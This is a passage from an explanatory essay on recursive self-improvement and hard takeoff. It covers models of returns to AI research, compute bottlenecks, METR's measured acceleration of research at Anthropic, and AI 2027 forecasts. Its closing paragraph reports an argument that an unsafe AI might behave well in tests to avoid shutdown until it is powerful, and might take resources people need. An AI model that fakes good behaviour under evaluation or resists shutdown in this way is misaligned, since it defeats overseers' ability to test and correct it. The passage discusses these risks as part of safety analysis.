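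Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. The value of *r* then determines whether progress speeds up or slows down:

1. One doubling of research produces *r* doublings of efficiency, so one doubling of efficiency needs 1/*r* doublings of research. Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Cumulative research grows by this same factor for every doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last.
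3. Once software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research gets done twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so the doubling time stays the same. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

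| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% more | 29% less | 20 months | About 20 months |
| 1.2 | 78% more | 11% less | 38 months | About 55 months |
| 1 | 100% more | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 169% more | 35% more | 27 years | Never |

Research gets harder in every row, even the first. Growth stops accelerating only when each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. Yudkowsky's 1996 series has the same threshold.

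The formula also shows how favourable Bostrom's example was. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, every doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas with any finite *r* each doubling needs more than the last. Constant recalcitrance, the 13-year row in the earlier table, is equivalent to *r* = 1.

Even at *r* = 2, the first doubling in the table takes six months and the whole process takes more than a year and a half, which is too long for a hard takeoff. But a doubling every six months is close to the pace at which people already improve AI software. If handing the research to AI immediately made it ten times faster, the first doubling would take about 18 days. The other times in the table would also shrink tenfold, so the formula would reach infinity after about two months at *r* = 2 and five and a half months at *r* = 1.2. A large initial speedup is plausible under some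 definitions of full automation. In the one that Cunningham quotes from Davidson and Tom Houlden, the AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The formula leaves out the time needed to train each new model, which would slow all of this down.

### Where the doublings stop

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so every explosion in the table must end before its date of infinity. If the limit were a thousandfold gain, an explosion would stop about three weeks before that date at *r* = 2 and about 17 months before it at *r* = 1.2. A limit can therefore make an explosion much smaller without slowing its early part.

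In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the explosion's size by combining *r* with guesses about the initial speedup and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

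These are years of total progress at the recent pace, from both more computing and better software. Computing for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so together they have grown 12- to 15-fold a year. For software alone to match three years of this progress, its efficiency would have to double 11 or 12 times, and to match ten years, 36 to 39 times.

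In the equation alone, fitting ten years of progress into one is not much harder than fitting three. At *r* = 1.2, 11 doublings (three years of progress) fit into a year if the first takes about eight weeks, and 36 (ten years) fit if it takes about six. Davidson and Houlden give much lower odds for ten years, probably because *r* may be below 1 or software may reach its limits first. Three years of progress in one year would be extraordinary, but it would be a hard takeoff only if superintelligence were already quite close.

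### Estimates of *r*

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. In a simple estimate, Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They infer the growth in effort from the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold.

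That puts *r* almost exactly on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, and the data are too poor to show which side it is on. The same paper lists several published estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The next table gives the *r* that each would imply if research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text.

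| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, older estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

If research effort only doubled each year, every value of *r* in the table would be about 60 percent higher, and the top one would be 3.3. The plausible range therefore runs from a process that fades quickly to one that accelerates sharply. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. This implies an *r* of about 0.9, in the lower half of the range.

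Forethought's central estimate of about five doublings of efficiency for each doubling of the pace corresponds to *r* = 1.25, a little above the boundary. But Forethought's studies do not independently support one another. Davidson and Houlden note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate depends on weak data and on models that describe research badly. They find some evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, but consider this conclusion very uncertain and call for targeted experiments. They seem right, because all the estimates of *r* come from a period when people did most of the research and the supply of chips grew every year. A software intelligence explosion would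 change both conditions.

### Experiments and computing power

The most important objection is that adding AI researchers would not increase the number of ideas they could test if the number of chips stayed fixed. AI researchers learn by training models and seeing what happens, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

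How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Let *s* be the weight of research labour in total research effort, so that doubling the labour alone multiplies the effort by 2^*s*. Step 3 of the derivation assumed that *s* is 1. In general, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − *s*) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*s*.

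If labour and experiments matter equally, *s* is 1/2 and *r* has to be above 2 for an explosion. Economists often estimate such weights from spending, on the assumption that companies divide their money sensibly. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that means *s* is 1/3, *r* has to be above 3. With *s* at 1/3 and *r* at 1.2, each doubling would take 41 percent longer than the last, so growth would slow down.

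The formula still allows labour to replace experiments to some degree, but in the worst case labour can't replace them at all. If a new method needs a hundred test runs and the available chips can handle only ten a week, the work takes ten weeks, however many researchers there are.

The main reply is that better software allows more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both double with software efficiency, and the condition goes back to *r* greater than 1. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Yudkowsky made a general version of this point in 2013, arguing that a capable AI would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, unlike uranium bricks, which don't resist the insertion of a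 control rod.

This reply is strongest if small experiments are enough to test new methods. If a method has to work on the largest models, researchers may need to test it at close to full size, and a fixed number of chips can run no more full-size tests than before. In the first two rows of the last table, efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that size matters. Some improvements may help only when developers have enough computing power to use them.

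Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which an AI's capability is its computing power multiplied by the smaller of its computing power and the quality of its algorithms. Suppose computing power is 100. Raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing until someone installs more chips. If AI development were like this, a software-only explosion would stop almost as soon as it began.

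But they also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had. Past progress can't show how many such methods exist, because hardly anyone needed them.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They compared how companies' use of each changed as prices changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The objection gives serious reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but nobody has shown that it rules one out.

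### A test for partly automated research

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends it to the present, when AI does only part. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without extra people or chips, if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the returns to research, *r*;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent;
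- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent.

When AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort, the product of the last two numbers is 1, and the test is again whether *r* is greater than 1.

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Historically, models have gained one point on the index for roughly every 15 percent increase in effective computing power. If *r* is 1, the loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive.

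They compare this with what has happened since early 2025. According to Anthropic's own engineers, research productivity rose at most fourfold over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 9 percent a point. The authors think this is probably an overestimate. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

This result depends heavily on *r*, and a modest error in any of the numbers behind it could reverse it. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent figure would already be above it. But if productivity had only doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold for either value of *r*.

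The return is also changing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Passing the threshold would still not guarantee a hard takeoff. In their models, acceleration can begin and then stop, for instance if AI speeds up only part of the work and the rest becomes the bottleneck. It can also stop if a process is already close to its limit, since code running at 50 percent of its maximum speed can only become twice as fast.

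Progress could also accelerate in only some abilities, as in the version of the argument that Chalmers gives for programming ability. The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research, and AI can improve quickly at many of these because a computer can check the results. An explosion limited to these abilities would not directly produce superintelligence, but it could lead there if the AI discovered, for example, a method that lets models learn new skills from very few examples.

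In a wider, economic loop, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This could overcome a shortage of computing power, and it can sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone is too weak. But manufacturers have to build the chips and power companies have to supply electricity, so this loop is much slower and fits a takeoff of years better than one of weeks.

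AI companies could settle much of this. They know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for internal research, but publish little of it. The most direct test would be to randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, the computing objection would be much weaker.

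## Measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use their AI to build its successors. In 2026 an outside assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The head of Google DeepMind made the much vaguer claim that AI's help was a major factor in the company's progress. The two companies offer the first real test of the self-improvement loop that Good described in 1965, although AI so far does only part of the work in it.

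### What METR measured at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

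METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a computer program or a language model can grade the result. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

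The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It included models that Anthropic never released, which it dated by when most employees could first use them.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 times the old pace, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

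Results from the unreleased models make a lasting increase in pace more likely. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend. The difference matters for a takeoff because a single jump doesn't speed up later progress. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year, a single 10-point jump and a lasting doubling of the pace both produce a 20-point rise in the first year. In the second year, scores rise by 20 points if the pace has doubled, compared with 10 after a single jump.

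Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that several measures of AI progress sped up around when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in 2024. If Anthropic benefited from this later than its rivals, part of its acceleration was catching up.

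The two indexes may also measure somewhat different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents are more useful for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but a focus on coding and agent tasks would also make the index a worse guide to whether AI is improving at other tasks.

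### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, each year now brings an extra year of progress at the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.8 years of that. AI assistance alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, the same 80 percent share would mean AI raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, and if it was three times, to 2.6 times.

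The 80 percent figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR thought that other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the main cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

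METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

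software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

For software progress to become three times as fast while the computing for experiments stays on its old trend, AI must make research labour about 7.4 times as productive. If the company also triples that computing, labour only has to become three times as productive. Labour then contributes a factor of about 1.8 to the speed-up, and the extra computing a factor of about 1.6.

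Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which is consistent with the arithmetic, since labour's 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. However, he infers this from what Anthropic had reason to do, and showing how many chips the company moved to experiments would take more data. The split also depends partly on how one assigns credit, because the extra chips would have been less useful without AI to write the experiments. The distinction between AI labour and chips is crucial for a hard takeoff because a company can copy an AI researcher in moments but can't triple its supply of chips in a few weeks.

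Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions. Midway through that work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

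In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. That wording could describe a wide range of speed-ups, but according to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

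### Code, tasks and overall progress

Anthropic's figures are more dramatic than METR's, but they measure code output instead. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

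The overall gain can be much smaller than the gain in coding speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 writing code and 50 choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the project takes 55, so the project as a whole is only about 1.8 times faster.

Making the coding twice as fast again would save only two and a half more days. Making the other half of the work twice as fast would save 25, and the project would then take 30 days, less than a third of the original time. The parts that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole project can get, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck and staff have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

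The example assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. Under that assumption, the amount of code could at most double, because even if coding took no time, people could use the freed half of their day only to complete twice as many projects. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code, so they must be replacing some of their other work with code or writing code that is worth less.

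Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates what the eightfold increase in code implies if code can partly replace other work. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes with different assumptions about how easily code replaces other work. Because experiments still need chips, Kwa uses Greenblatt's model to convert the result into overall research speed. With computing unchanged, research becomes only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast, even if all the code is as good as before.

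Anthropic's eightfold increase in code may overstate its gain in productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very imprecise. If Anthropic's code per task has grown by the same factor, the eightfold increase represents only about 4.4 times as much work. Kwa calculates that researchers would then be only about twice as productive, after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. The increase also includes code that people would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's own central estimate is a productivity gain of about 2.5 times.

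Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff put the average speed-up in their own work at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They were less used to the tools than Anthropic's staff are now, but the trial is still a good reason to discount such polls.

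| What the figure measures | Speed-up at Anthropic | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 times | April to June 2026 | Counts quantity, not usefulness |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | 4 times | March 2026 | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed | 12 times | October 2026 | Informal polls |
| Kwa's estimate of researcher output, from the code figure | 2.8 times | April to June 2026 | Assumes new code is as useful as old |
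| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | 2 times | Year to October 2026 | Covers only well-specified tasks |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from overall progress back to the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to more than double its pace for total progress to double. For example, if software normally supplies half of all progress, it must go three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three.
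2. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips are equally important and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months of this, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast.

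Cotra's figure of ten is far above Kwa's estimate that researchers need to be about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. The gap arises mostly because Kwa's calculation leaves out her first and third steps, not because they disagree about how useful AI is. Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but this is weak support because the polls are unreliable and her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, Cotra's second step also overstates how productive researchers need to be.

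### The work that still needs people

Anthropic divides model development into engineering and research, and Claude is best at the parts of both where someone else has set the goal. The company tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs would speed up as much.

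Claude has also run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

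Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, then prompted various models to suggest a different next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

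METR came to a similar view from its interviews. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

Anthropic replies that needing people to choose research directions may not hold progress back much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions takes 5 percent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research could still become 20 times faster. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance, because a team that picks the wrong experiment wastes the work and computing time that follow. Anthropic's argument is stronger for routine improvements than for the new ideas that might be needed if current methods stop working.

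### Google DeepMind's faster releases

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models, and links this help to the laboratory's faster release schedule.

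AI could be doing a large part of the research while progress stays on its old trend, because each advance takes more research than the last. Suppose a company needs three times as much research effort as last year to keep up the same rate of improvement. If new staff and chips only double its effort, it falls behind the trend. If AI then makes that effort 1.5 times as productive, the company is back on the trend, and its managers can fairly call AI a major factor even though its models are improving no faster than before. More frequent releases don't show acceleration either, since a company can release the same progress in smaller steps. In 2025, Google DeepMind measured a 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve, which was far too small to double the pace of progress by itself.

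If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it should have gained about a year's progress on its rivals, but the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close together at the end of 2026. Anthropic may have started behind, the others may have sped up too, or the gap may be in unreleased models. The figure of 1.4 for all developers combined is some evidence of a smaller speed-up across the industry.

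### Whether the speed-up will compound

A constant doubling would not be an intelligence explosion, for which AI would have to speed up research by more and more.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will. If Tadepalli is right, researchers would need ever more chips for their experiments. People still review the code and choose research directions, and this work will take up more of the total time as everything else speeds up. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much as benchmark tasks. AI could then become very good at the measurable parts of research while the rest advances slowly.

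Cotra's third step contains the best reply. If ideas were getting harder to find more quickly and AI's help had stayed the same, progress should already be slowing towards its old pace. If Anthropic has kept up a doubled pace for a year, its AI must have been contributing more and more. Cotra expects this to continue as the models improve, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The reply assumes that the doubling is real and lasting, that AI is its main cause, and that the old trend needed a steady increase in effort. METR's public evidence supports all three assumptions, but not firmly.

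METR also found nothing clearly about to stop the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers saw no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back. This finding carries some weight because METR saw internal forecasts that outsiders can't see. But Anthropic redacted the details, and bottlenecks often become visible only when the work around them speeds up, as happened with code review.

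Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In April, Anthropic described its own acceleration from AI as "well short of" a lasting doubling. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Anthropic considers it most likely that AI development becomes largely automated while people continue to set its direction, but it doesn't rule out a stall or AI that designs its successors alone.

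### What the early forecasts would predict now

Several of the early models are detailed enough to predict what should happen after AI has doubled the pace of progress. The table starts each model at that point. It uses the middle budget for Solomonoff's model and the figures from Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky for Christiano's.

| Forecast | Time until the pace doubles again | Time until infinity, or the end of the takeoff |
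|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff (1985) | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| Yudkowsky's series (1996) | 1 year | 2 years |
| Bostrom's example (2014) | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Christiano (2021) | About 6 months | About 1 year |

The comparison is rough, because Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described the price and speed of computers, while METR measured benchmark scores. If October 2026 is the starting point, progress should reach four times its old pace by about April 2027 on Christiano's figures, by the autumn of 2027 in Bostrom's example and Yudkowsky's series, and not until 2029 in Solomonoff's equations. If the pace is still only double in 2030, all four were wrong about what would happen after the pace doubled.

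The other forecasts apply less directly to this stage. Good's explosion starts with a machine that already surpasses every person, so nothing at Anthropic or Google DeepMind tests his forecast yet. Vinge expected a hard takeoff to come without obvious precursors, but a measured doubling of research speed is a very obvious one. Hanson expected many groups to advance together, which fits the close race between companies, but he was forecasting the growth of the whole economy, which a benchmark index does little to measure.

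Yudkowsky's 1998 theory is the hardest to test. It predicts a long period in which AI gives limited help, then a sudden rise once AI understands its own design well enough to improve itself without people. A gradual doubling while people still make the main decisions could be the last part of that period or, equally, the start of Christiano's smoother takeoff. The two theories differ most on what happens once AI takes over those decisions, and neither company has reached that point.

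The data aren't yet enough to distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one. They show that AI was already speeding up its own development before it could do all of the work, which makes a takeoff with no warning less likely. They are much weaker evidence about how long the final stage would last. In Bostrom's example, growth is steepest in the last week or so, and measurements from the first few months would look much the same whether or not that growth followed.

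The method is also too slow to track a hard takeoff as it happens. METR needed models from a full year to estimate the new pace, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. A two-month takeoff could begin and end during a single assessment.

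## What a hard takeoff would change

### Timing

If human-level AI arrived in mid-2035, superintelligence would follow by about early 2036 in a hard takeoff, but not until 2055 in a soft takeoff lasting twenty years. A government that plans to wait for human-level AI before deciding what to do about superintelligence is therefore relying on a soft takeoff.

AI that does only part of the research brings forward both human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose that, without AI help, human-level AI is ten years of research away and superintelligence another ten. If AI assistants double the pace from today, human-level AI arrives in five years. If human-level AI then makes research a hundred times faster than the unassisted pace, superintelligence follows about five weeks later. The assistants bring superintelligence forward by five years without shortening the takeoff. METR's estimate for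 Anthropic suggests that the company may already have doubled its pace of research this way.

The best-known recent forecast of a short takeoff is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*.

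In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the estimates used in the story. They assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. They then estimated how long people alone would need to reach each later milestone, and how much AI would speed up the work.

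| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next milestone if only people did the research | Speed-up of software progress from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 times |
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher, but faster | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
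| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

People working without AI would need well over a century for all this, but the median forecast is about a year. For example, a step that would take people 19 years would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the step, and the median result is about four months.

A year is slightly too long for a hard takeoff, but in the story only about four months separate AI that matches the best human researchers from superintelligence, which is short enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, wide enough to include both a hard takeoff and an explosion that fizzles out. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

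The year 2027 was never a confident prediction, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

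Much of the delay came from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding, and so the start of the takeoff, three to five years later than the old model had. This was largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Coding agents then improved faster than the forecasters had expected, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

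The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), again brought the dates slightly closer and estimated that real progress was going 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. It also added the time needed to train a new AI with each improved method, which the model had left out, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed a 25 percent chance that unforeseen delays would stretch the time from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months.

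Even Lifland did not consider a hard takeoff the most likely outcome. In December 2025 he gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance in under three.

Many other forecasters expect human-level AI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, people with an excellent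 record of predicting events, was 2047.

The two groups are about twenty years apart on when a takeoff could start, although the panel's milestone is, if anything, easier to reach. Some of the gap arises because the AI Futures forecasters now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

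A takeoff could begin while most of the economy looks much as it does now. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because that research is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and the companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. People watching employment figures for signs of a takeoff could therefore miss it. Chan and colleagues also describe a more reassuring possibility that would give everyone else some notice: AI becomes superhuman at a few subjects, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general.

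### Getting safety right the first time

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Suppose a serious fault in an AI takes four months to find, understand and fix, and ten generations separate human level from superintelligence. If a new generation arrives every year, engineers can fix each one before the next, but if one arrives every week, the tenth will be running before they have fixed the first. Their original safety methods would then have to work on systems far more capable than any they had tested them on.

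Yudkowsky wrote about this danger in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued briefly that an AI with human-like research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. It could threaten people without hating them, because it might have other uses for the energy and other resources they need to survive. An unsafe AI might also behave well until it was powerful, to avoid being shut down, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

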